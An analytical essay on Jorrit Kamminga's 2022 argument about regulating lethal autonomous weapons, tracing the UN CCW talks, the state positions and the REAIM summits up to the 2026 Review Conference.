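# Jorrit Kamminga on Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons at the United Nations

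## Who is Jorrit Kamminga, and what is the UN trying to regulate?

Jorrit Kamminga (born 1976) is a Dutch policy researcher who writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence in defence. The main public source for Kamminga's views on regulating this technology is *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile*, a 2022 article for the national security website War on the Rocks. A few sentences in the article are about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but still have no treaty on them.

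### From drug policy to defence AI

Kamminga came to military AI from drug policy and peacebuilding. Kamminga's doctorate in international relations, from the University of Valencia (2014), was about alternative development in Colombia, which means helping farmers in drug-producing regions earn a legal living. A short biography, Food for Transformation's *Jorrit Kamminga*, also lists consultancy on the UN's World Drug Reports of 2015 and 2022. Kamminga has also long focused on Afghanistan, working there for a think tank, the International Council on Security and Development, and then spending more than six years at the aid organisation Oxfam on peacebuilding in Afghanistan, Yemen, South Sudan and elsewhere. From 2012 to 2023, Kamminga was also an associate fellow at Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations. Kamminga's writing on military AI is mostly about politics and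 institutions, and this background doesn't include training in arms-control law or weapons engineering.

In January 2021 Kamminga left Oxfam for RAIN, a research firm specialising in AI and defence, first as director of its ethics division. RAIN's customers have a stake in military technology. In July 2022 RAIN Research Group (2022) advertised reports for startups, venture capital firms, analysts and national security executives. One, with Kamminga as lead author, maps 500 people who shape AI and defence in the United States. Another covers 40 venture capital firms and 150 companies with venture backing. Kamminga said the ethics division helped clients to follow the arguments and to "think ahead and prepare for the impact of new regulation". A month earlier, in a release from RAIN Research Group (2022), Kamminga said that AI in defence "mandates a re-examination of the ethics of war".

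The firm later built RAINCLOUD, an invitation-only online network where defence companies meet and show products at virtual booths. RAIN Defense + AI's *RAINCLOUD, a Defense + AI Platform Launches in Stornoway, Scotland* (2023) names two retired generals and an investor from Cerberus Capital among the advisers. IDGA's undated company profile, *RAINCLOUD DEFENSE*, describes membership as free and lists over 7,000 members and 5,000 companies.

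By late 2024 Kamminga was senior consultant for policy at RAINCLOUD. It is unclear whether Kamminga still holds that title. An April 2026 press release from Nicholson MacDonald Group (2026), a consultancy that RAINCLOUD's founder Norine MacDonald set up with one of those generals, lists Kamminga as the contact for RAINCLOUD Group but gives no job title.

Kamminga's employer, RAIN, is somewhat relevant to how one reads his commentary. Some of its clients make or finance the kind of technology that a treaty might restrict, so someone who advises them has a reason to treat regulation as something to prepare for rather than campaign for. But Kamminga is fairly critical of the defence establishment in the 2022 article, which suggests he was not writing to please those clients.

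### Which weapons count

States have not fully agreed on a definition of LAWS. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, gives a useful one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper updated in December 2025. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes if the reading matches a stored "target profile".

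Some loitering munitions (small aircraft with warheads) are built to destroy air-defence radars. The crew launches the munition towards an area, where it circles. When its receiver picks up a signal that fits the profile of an enemy radar, it dives and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the type of target but not the particular radar or the time of the attack, and may learn of both only afterwards.

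Nothing in this requires AI. The ICRC even counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the victim's own approach sets them off.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person watches the video feed, picks the target and fires. This is true even if software flies the drone or keeps a missile locked on to a target the pilot has already chosen. The ICRC also excludes decision-support software, which might sift intelligence and recommend targets to a commander, because a human still orders the strike. It is fair to ask how much that human really decides when approving a long list of suggestions at speed, but that question is separate from the one before the UN talks.

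Militaries already use autonomous weapons, mostly within narrow limits. The weapons typically target radars, warships and incoming missiles, usually in places without civilians, and an operator can nearly always step in. The ICRC worries that these limits are loosening as armed forces invest in swarms, AI for targeting and weapons for a wider range of targets.

### How the UN makes rules on weapons

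The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The convention contains general provisions, while separate protocols set the rules on particular weapons. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. For example, Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, and Protocol IV, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people. Supporters of a legally binding instrument on LAWS have mostly wanted a sixth protocol.

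Supporters of a new treaty often cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. Governments disagreed over whether existing law already prohibited those weapons, and banned them anyway to make the law clear (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The precedent is weaker for autonomous weapons because several kinds are already in service. By the ICRC's own account, full compliance with the laser ban was possible because nobody had yet fielded blinding lasers.

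The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the body that discusses LAWS. It is open to every party to the CCW, and more than 70 took part in 2022, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The ICRC and campaign groups also attend. The GGE can examine proposals, work out possible measures and recommend them to the parties, but it cannot adopt a treaty and needs a mandate from the parties to negotiate one.

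The CCW works by consensus, so it adopts a decision only if no party objects. As Human Rights Watch explained in 2021, a LAWS protocol would therefore need agreement at several stages. The GGE would recommend negotiations, the Review Conference (a meeting of the parties held about every five years) would approve a mandate, and the parties would then negotiate and adopt a text. A single state could stop the process at any stage. One argument for the rule is that a protocol that passed would have the consent of the countries with the largest arsenals. Human Rights Watch objects that the rule produces weak texts and favours large military powers, which are generally the only states willing to block decisions.

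States have negotiated weapons bans outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) before. In 1996 the CCW parties agreed to restrict anti-personnel landmines but would not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to Ottawa. They agreed on a ban within about a year, and 164 states had joined it by 2021. Norway led a similar effort that produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008.

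The other option is the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. In 2016 it voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations on banning nuclear weapons. The resulting treaty passed in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, which would have been enough to block the treaty under CCW rules.

But under the UN Charter, the General Assembly's resolutions on weapons are recommendations to governments. They carry political weight but have no legal force of their own, so a majority cannot impose rules on the minority. The Assembly can launch treaty negotiations, as it did in 2016 for a ban on nuclear weapons, but the treaty binds only the countries that join. No nuclear-armed state has joined that ban, and a LAWS treaty made this way could have the same problem.

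### Ban some, regulate the rest

Much of the argument over content is about the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC's version would prohibit any autonomous weapon whose workings and effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. An example would be an attack drone whose machine-learning software keeps changing what it treats as a target after launch. The ICRC argues that using a weapon its operator cannot predict amounts to firing without knowing what it will hit.

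A warship's close-in weapon system would fall in the regulated tier. This is an automatic gun that detects incoming missiles and shoots them down, often with little time to spare. The ICRC would allow it to fire only at objects that are military by nature, for a restricted time and over a restricted area, with no civilians present. A human should be able to supervise it and switch it off. If that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

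The ICRC would also ban every autonomous weapon that targets people, however reliable, as would Human Rights Watch. A soldier who is wounded or tries to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and a sensor matching bodies to a profile may well miss the change. A tank, by contrast, remains a military object whatever its crew is doing. The GGE already agreed in 2019 that nobody may use a LAWS that is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, so a ban limited to those weapons would mostly restate what governments accept. Banning weapons that target people would change the law more than any other part of the two-tier approach.

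The other recurring phrase is "meaningful human control", the requirement that people understand and influence a weapon enough to be responsible for its use of force. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to make this a general obligation. Brazil, Chile and Mexico pointed out at the 2021 talks that existing law does not contain the concept.

The ICRC's legal analysis gives some idea of what human control would require in practice, though it mostly refers to human judgement. Before activating a weapon, a commander must assess whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and time it is active. That is manageable for the radar-hunting munition over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, but probably not over a city for a day, because the enemy may park a radar beside a hospital in the meantime. So the degree of control depends on where and how long a force uses the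 weapon as well as on its design. The phrase alone doesn't specify how much control is enough, which may be part of why it is easy to support.

### The talks up to September 2022

The CCW parties took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the Fifth Review Conference then created the GGE. The group held its first session in November 2017 and concluded that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to LAWS.

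Agreeing on what to do about them was harder. By 2018 the group was considering four options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies, or no further legal measures. In 2019 the parties endorsed guiding principles, which affirm that humanitarian law applies and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles leave all four options open, which is presumably why all the parties could accept them.

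After that the talks stalled. The GGE could not agree on a substantive report for its 2020 session, or on conclusions or recommendations in 2021. By Human Rights Watch's count, most states that gave a view at the September and October 2021 session wanted new law, including at least 20 that spoke individually, as well as the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing countries. India, Russia and the United States were the most notable opponents, and held that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. China took no clear position on that point.

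The Sixth Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021 and did not open negotiations. It decided that the GGE should keep considering proposals and work out "possible measures" by consensus, and it gave the group ten days of meetings for the following year (decision reproduced in United Nations, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022).

Those ten days produced little. The report that the GGE adopted on 29 July 2022 affirms that states are responsible for their wrongful acts, including any involving LAWS, and that they must comply with humanitarian law. No government had seriously disputed either point. The report also recommends that the work continue and "intensify".

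The list of papers attached to the report is more informative. It includes a "Draft Protocol VI" submitted by eleven states, among them Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria. The United States and five allies had instead proposed principles and good practices, and Russia had submitted a paper on how existing international law applies. None of the draft protocol's sponsors was a major military power, and when Kamminga's article appeared on 27 September 2022, the CCW parties had not agreed to negotiate on it or any other text.

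## Why did Kamminga doubt that a treaty was coming, and what did they propose?

*More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile* is mostly about how armed forces, especially those of the United States, adopt AI faster than they work out how to use it ethically. LAWS appear only as an example. Kamminga doesn't mention the CCW, the GGE, the General Assembly or the two-tier approach, so attributing a view on them to Kamminga would be guesswork.

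### Speed, rivals and the missing treaty

Kamminga starts with how defence ministries now buy technology. Over the previous decade, the American military had adopted Silicon Valley's habits, with quick prototypes, constant software updates and products from venture-backed startups. What Kamminga calls "ethical due care" takes time, because someone has to check that a system is fair and transparent and doesn't cause unintended or disproportionate harm, and presumably check again when the software changes.

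Governments accept this because they fear losing to a rival. Kamminga's main evidence is the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. The commission warned that the United States had to do better or China might gain a decisive lead. Putting ethical checks in order before fielding more AI was not its core recommendation. Kamminga also quotes the UK government's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, which aims to "adopt and exploit AI at pace and scale". The quotation is a little selective, since the strategy also aims to promote security, stability and democratic values. But Kamminga claims only that ethics has become a by-product of the competition, and that governments that prepare for AI warfare out of fear make it more likely.

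Kamminga wrote that around 30 countries wanted a pre-emptive ban on LAWS, but that "a credible text has not appeared on the horizon". The biggest military powers preferred new guidelines, more research or the status quo, and research and development continued with hardly any ethical debate to slow it. Kamminga doesn't spell out why this makes a treaty unlikely, but we can infer that the countries with the most to give up are also the most worried about falling behind, and nobody else can make them sign.

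Kamminga returned to competitive pressure in *Ukraine: A Living Lab for AI Warfare*, an article written with Robin Fontes, a retired US Army major general and former deputy commanding general for operations at Army Cyber Command. National Defense magazine published it in March 2023. Some references give 2024, but GZERO Media's *Ukraine's AI battlefield* already quoted the phrase "living lab for AI warfare" in February 2024.

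The Ukraine article adds that an AI system, unlike an artillery shell, can improve through use in war, because its makers collect more data the longer it is in use. In the extracts reprinted in OODA Loop's *Ukraine is a Master Class in Cyber Defense* (2023), Fontes and Kamminga call it a "tragic paradox" that each day of fighting trains these systems to be more effective in the next war. If that is right, a country that holds back for an ethical review loses data as well as time, so restraint would put it at a greater disadvantage than the 2022 article suggested.

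The Ukraine article offers weaker evidence about autonomous weapons themselves. Fontes and Kamminga wrote that a drone war is not automatically an AI war, and that AI was most widely used in Ukraine to analyse satellite images and other location data. Those uses are not LAWS, because people still choose the targets. The technology has since moved closer to LAWS. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes Russian Lancet loitering munitions with onboard Nvidia modules that recognise targets in the last phase of flight. It also describes how military spending elsewhere shifted towards autonomous systems after drones proved decisive in Ukraine.

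### Thirty countries or a majority?

Kamminga's count of 30 covers only countries that wanted a pre-emptive ban. It leaves out the many governments that wanted another kind of treaty, such as a two-tier one. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that most of the CCW parties that gave a view at that autumn's talks wanted a legally binding instrument. In *An Agenda for Action* (2022), published about two months after Kamminga's article, the organization reported that more than 70 states considered a new treaty necessary.

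Later counts are higher still, though they measure slightly different things. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that more than 120 countries supported calls to negotiate a treaty. Its *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives a narrower count of 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and has a reason to count generously. Even so, anyone who used Kamminga's figure of 30 to measure support for new law in 2022 would have missed more than half of it.

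The claim that there was "no credible text" is harder to judge, because texts did exist. The draft Protocol VI was before the GGE by July 2022, and seven European states had submitted a paper that would prohibit weapons entirely outside human control and regulate the others. If "credible" means that a major military power was prepared to negotiate on the text, Kamminga was right, because no such text existed.

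The description of what the powers wanted is also fairly accurate. According to *An Agenda for Action*, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all opposed a binding protocol at the December 2021 Review Conference. Some of the major powers argued for voluntary commitments such as manuals or codes of best practice, while Russia opposed new rules of any kind. The description fits China less well, because China had taken no clear position on whether existing law was enough.

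The rivalry between these powers also disrupted the talks. In March 2022, weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to adopt the GGE's agenda on the grounds that its representatives couldn't travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days, and the group spent the other three in informal, closed sessions.

Kamminga leaves out these governments' case for the weapons. At the July 2022 session, Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that a machine cannot panic. Cuba answered that a human tendency to panic might be a good thing. The argument about casualties is convenient for countries that are developing such weapons, but a government that accepts it has a reason to resist a ban even without rivals. Kamminga's explanation is nearly all about competition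 and doesn't account for that reason.

### A treaty without the major powers

Campaigners propose negotiating a treaty without the unwilling powers. The treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all came about this way, after governments lost patience with forums that required consensus. *An Agenda for Action* attributes their success to negotiations in which the participating countries shared an aim, could decide by vote, set a deadline, and included survivors, experts and campaign groups. The United States, Russia and China joined none of the three treaties, so the refusal of the big powers doesn't by itself prevent a treaty.

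A LAWS treaty would have limited effect if the main makers and users of the weapons stayed out, as they probably would. Human Rights Watch replies that a ban can also change the behaviour of states that don't join, by making a weapon disreputable. Its best example is the United States, which never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. When Human Rights Watch was writing in 2021, the United States had carried out only one cluster munition strike since the convention was adopted in 2008.

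That example has become less convincing. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. These governments were acting on the kind of fear Kamminga describes, and five of them had agreed to the ban they were abandoning. A stigma seems unlikely to hold better for autonomous weapons, which can keep working when jamming cuts the link to an operator and which several armies regard as the future.

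Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) found that most states still saw the CCW as the best forum in 2025. Their chapter, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, appeared in the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. They also mention a possible process outside the UN, whose appeal would depend on whether the GGE could agree on a way forward in 2026.

### Four uses for voluntary principles

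With no treaty in sight, Kamminga saw governments adopting principles that no outside body can enforce. The US Department of Defense adopted five in February 2020, requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO adopted similar principles in October 2021, as did the United Kingdom in June 2022. Kamminga calls this a form of self-regulation, as does *Taming the Killer Robot*, a paper on the ethics of military AI from the US Air Force's Air University. Kamminga thinks such principles might do four things.

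They might be a stopgap until governments turn them into law. Kamminga didn't expect that to happen soon, and saw no bureaucratic or political will for it in Washington.

They might also stay in place as a substitute for law. Critics would call that "ethics-washing", and Kamminga grants that one could see it that way. But Kamminga also thinks a public promise has some force of its own, because a ministry that makes one arguably has to report its progress and explain any gap between the promise and its conduct. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) offers modest support for this. It covers progress since 2024 and the move "from policy to practice", though the ministry is assessing itself. The promise seems to have had less force in the United States. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026) quotes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary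 Pete Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI.

A third use is to put pressure on suppliers. If the Pentagon must be able to trust and explain its AI, it can demand the same of the companies that sell to it, and Kamminga names several startups that offer tools for explaining what a model did. Kamminga admits that the concept of explainable AI was still too unsettled to write into a procurement law, and that an explainable system could still behave badly on a chaotic battlefield.

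Kamminga doesn't seem to have considered that a customer could press a supplier to drop its ethical limits. By Hiebert's account, the AI company Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until the models were reliable enough not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. It also refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from many military contractors, and made a deal with its competitor OpenAI the same day. OpenAI's head of national security said that its contract keeps the models out of the weapons themselves by limiting them to cloud services. Still, startups considering ethical conditions of their own will have noticed that the Pentagon punished a supplier for insisting on limits.

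Finally, the principles might set an example that countries outside NATO could copy. Even countries that don't care about AI ethics might have to take it seriously if they buy their technology from countries that do. Kamminga raises the objection that the moral high ground isn't worth much with Russian tanks at your doorstep. The article's answer is that ethics expresses a country's core values and shouldn't depend on what China or Russia might do. That is a respectable moral position, but it won't reassure a defence minister who has to plan for a Russian attack.

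### Kamminga's remedies and the REAIM summits

Kamminga first asks governments to carry out the principles they already have. In Kamminga's view, the best effort so far came from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms. In November 2021 it issued guidelines for checking each project against the principles throughout its life. Kamminga complains that Britain weakened its own principles by promising that its approach would "enable – rather than constrain" military AI. Three years later, an international commission on military AI was still calling for governments to turn principles into usable guidelines and standards. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, published the commission's report in September 2025.

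Kamminga also wants allies to put more money into responsible AI, share research and good practice, and bring in countries beyond NATO. This would help them agree on definitions and on what the principles require in practice. Kamminga returns to the LAWS debate as both a warning and an encouragement, because it shows "stark international divisions" but also a lot of common ground, for example on meaningful human control.

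This is about half right. States agree more on keeping humans involved than on whether the law requires it. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 most states in the GGE endorsed a related phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan said that humanitarian law already requires such control, while the United States called it useful guidance for obeying the law but denied that it was a legal duty. India and Israel had doubts about the phrase itself.

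The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, are the closest thing to the wider group that Kamminga wanted. REAIM deals with military AI in general, its declarations aren't binding, and it was never a route to a ban on LAWS. After the first summit, a Dutch member of parliament asked why the government hadn't sought a political commitment to a ban. In its reply, published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2023), the government said the summit was about the broader use of AI and pointed to other conferences for autonomous weapons.

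More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first REAIM declaration, in The Hague. More than 60 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The text contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. It was the first REAIM declaration that neither the United States nor China signed, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

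More countries joined afterwards. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45, including Britain, France, Turkey, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine. Several of the 45 build military drones. But Russia, Israel and India are missing, as are the two largest military powers.

Military competition was one reason for the poor result. Delegates told Reuters that another was tension between the United States and its European allies, which had made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly. American policy had also changed, and in December 2025 the United States was one of only five countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on military AI that the founders of REAIM had sponsored. When Kamminga wrote in 2022, the Pentagon was the leading example of a military with ethical principles, and the plan to spread such principles depended on the Pentagon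 more than Kamminga acknowledged.

All this is bad news for voluntary commitments as well as for a treaty, even though major powers might have been expected to sign non-binding promises to avoid stricter rules. *Navigating the AI frontier* (2025), a paper in the Journal of Strategic Studies, comes close to Kamminga's position by a different argument. It predicts that strong regulation of military AI is unlikely and that steps to shape behaviour are the most feasible in the short term. The A Coruña summit suggests that even modest steps are difficult when the largest powers have lost interest.

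Kamminga did not expect sharing good practice and earning a reputation for ethics to overcome the conflicting interests of rival powers, and saw no "silver bullet" in either international legislation or ethical regulation. Developers can build ethical principles into AI systems from the start, but that "only gets us halfway", and people still have to decide where to draw the line on AI in weapons. Adapting an image from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, Kamminga concluded that AI ethics will be like bicycle brakes on a hypersonic missile as long as countries think only about competing.

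This ending is weak because it relies on the political will that Kamminga has spent the article showing to be absent. Kamminga doesn't say whose decision it is or what might change their minds. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem more precisely at A Coruña. Dawn quotes Brekelmans as saying that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but don't want to tie their own hands while adversaries stay free. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does.

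Goodwill on one side doesn't solve that problem. The usual solution is an agreement that lets each side check whether the other is complying, which sounds much more like a treaty than a set of principles. Checking would be very hard with autonomous weapons, because a drone that waits for an operator's order may differ from one that doesn't only by a software setting that no inspector can see from outside. Kamminga doesn't discuss verification, though it may be as big an obstacle to a useful treaty as the attitude of the major powers.

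## Have the UN talks since 2022 borne out Kamminga's assessment?

When Kamminga wrote in 2022 that no credible treaty text was in sight, the GGE did not yet have a mandate to produce one. In November 2023 the CCW parties asked it for something close to that, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in time for the Review Conference at the end of 2026. An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments on both sides could accept the request. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, called the wording "a carefully crafted formula" in Netherlands and You's briefing on the mandate, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

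### The text agreed in September 2026

In den Bosch combined states' proposals into a rolling text in 2024 and revised it during the talks. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025 that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view. But the draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was subject to the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a single objection could reopen any paragraph.

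Some objections came very late. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought to the table at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September 2026, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting actually ended in the early hours of Saturday. In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

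The report defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life without intervention by a human operator. In August, the ICRC had already told governments not to weaken the definition in the July draft, which it describes as workable and principled (ICRC, 2026).

The text's definition covers the radar-hunting munition that circles over an area until it picks up an enemy signal, because the crew chooses only a type of target and the munition selects the particular radar to hit. In a United Nations transcript of the final session, in den Bosch explains that a system is different if the people planning the attack have determined the group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. A missile that can only attack the formation its crew has chosen would seem to fall outside the definition.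 In den Bosch also says that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Presumably a drone with an autonomous mode would count even if its crew never switched that mode on.

The text would prohibit LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law, not the munition as a type. The prohibition would cover a version that couldn't tell an air-defence radar from the radar at a civilian airport. Using that version would very likely be illegal already.

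An ordinary version would fall under the regulations. Its users would need to understand what it was likely to do in the circumstances, and to exercise enough control and judgement to stay within the law. The text also contains measures on legal reviews, reducing risk and holding people accountable. But France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the questions the group had not settled. That would include whether an army must review the weapon again if the manufacturer sends an update during a war that adds new radar signals to the munition's library. This is a large gap, given that constant software updates were one of the habits Kamminga worried about in 2022.

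The definition itself may be too broad. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", meaning that the weapon needed them to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In a modern network, one sensor might spot a target, a second confirm it and a third guide the strike, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Sari thinks that equipment nobody regards as a weapon could fall under the definition, and perhaps need a legal review, because it might feed into such an attack. In den Bosch maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

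The UN General Assembly has been more supportive of new rules, but it hasn't produced a text either. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to have the Secretary-General collect governments' views. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. Officials from 96 countries attended them on 12 and 13 May 2025. The consultations were open to countries outside the CCW and allowed more discussion of ethics and security, but they had no mandate to draft anything. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a third resolution, which encouraged the GGE to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations.

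Kamminga's first claim was right in 2022 but is now out of date. The United States, Russia, China and India have all now accepted a text, though none of them accepted the draft Protocol VI of 2022. They could accept the new text partly because it isn't binding.

### What the military powers want

Russia opposed new rules most bluntly at the preparatory meeting in September 2026. Its delegate said there was no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions because humanitarian law already applies in full, and argued that LAWS have big advantages for complying with that law. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion and called talks anywhere else counterproductive. It voted against all three General Assembly resolutions.

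The United States sounded much warmer but asked for something fairly similar. Its delegate praised the group's "tremendous accomplishments", then proposed a mandate of several years, more sessions a year, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. States would also voluntarily tell each other how they apply existing law. Some of this is reasonable, since the question of modified software is hard, but a government that wanted to prolong the talks would propose the same things. The United States had voted for the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024, but voted against the one in 2025.

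India's reasons were closer to those Kamminga would expect. It said that countries "inhabit different security realities" and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or hinder legitimate research. It wanted the GGE to keep deliberating and opposed any parallel set of rules, which helps explain its vote against the 2023 resolution.

China's position is less clear. Its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and a next step that everyone could accept, without saying whether the rules should be binding. In a 2022 working paper, China had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as indiscriminate, impossible to stop once launched and able to evolve on their own, among other things. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so China could support that ban without giving up much.

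Israel has long held that existing humanitarian law is enough. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Israel, Russia and the United States among the opponents of a binding treaty at the Review Conference.

Turkey, a major drone exporter but not one of the biggest powers, also resisted, saying that the GGE's work should not even serve as a step towards a binding instrument. Not all large militaries resist. France, which has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council, said that the next mandate could be to negotiate, although it would accept whatever could win consensus. Britain, which had opposed a protocol in 2021, welcomed the report and avoided the question.

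Supporters of a treaty mostly argued that it was urgently needed and would make the law clearer. Austria said that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that more deliberation would not settle what the GGE had failed to settle in its last week. Panama suggested that if the group was only going to repeat itself, it should meet for five days a year at most. South Africa also wanted negotiations, but warned against moving them out of the CCW because a forum without the major powers would deepen the divisions. This difference among supporters gives some protection to countries that want to go slowly.

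### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's count of supporters, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, was well above the 76 states that had favoured moving to negotiations in September. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) is the best account of the bargaining. Løvold plainly wants a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is clear without Løvold's interpretation.

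| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
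| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had backed the first version of the text, and a dozen states had wanted to finish within a year. According to Løvold, the United States and Russia gradually weakened the text during the week, and at the end Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Because the CCW works by consensus, the majority had to keep making concessions or leave without an agreement.

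*UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that the parties set 2028 as the target for a possible accord but left open whether it will be legally binding. Løvold calls the result "non-committal", which seems a little too harsh. The GGE's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and its new task is to produce the instrument. Diplomats also use "elaborate" for writing treaties. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. But that mandate specified a convention from the start, whereas the LAWS mandate doesn't, and Russia or the United States can refuse to accept a convention in 2028.

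Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, argues that presenting the choice as a treaty or nothing hides other options. Several came up in the talks. Switzerland was open to a package of legal rules and political commitments. India wanted a place where states could report how they apply the agreed principles at home, and the American idea of voluntary exchanges is similar. These would be worth having, since a government that will never sign a ban might still explain how it tests its drones. But the compromises met the same opposition as the treaty. Friday night's draft mixed binding and non-binding elements, the kind of middle option Blanchard has in mind, and it was dropped within hours. The word "instrument" still leaves room to try again.

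Kamminga's second claim has held up well. Russia and the United States prevented a mandate for binding rules, and India did not want one yet. But the claim is too broad to cover France, and it oversimplifies China's position. The United States has also hardened its position since Kamminga wrote, at least in its General Assembly votes.

### What is left of human control

Kamminga saw common ground on meaningful human control even in 2022, but the GGE never agreed on that phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes delegates debating "context-appropriate human judgment and control" at the group's September 2025 session. In a United Nations transcript of another session, Greece asks for control under a human chain of command and says it preferred the initial wording.

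After the report's adoption, delegations quoted the phrase "control and human judgment". The report requires both for compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. Italy's delegate added that people can exercise them "directly or indirectly".

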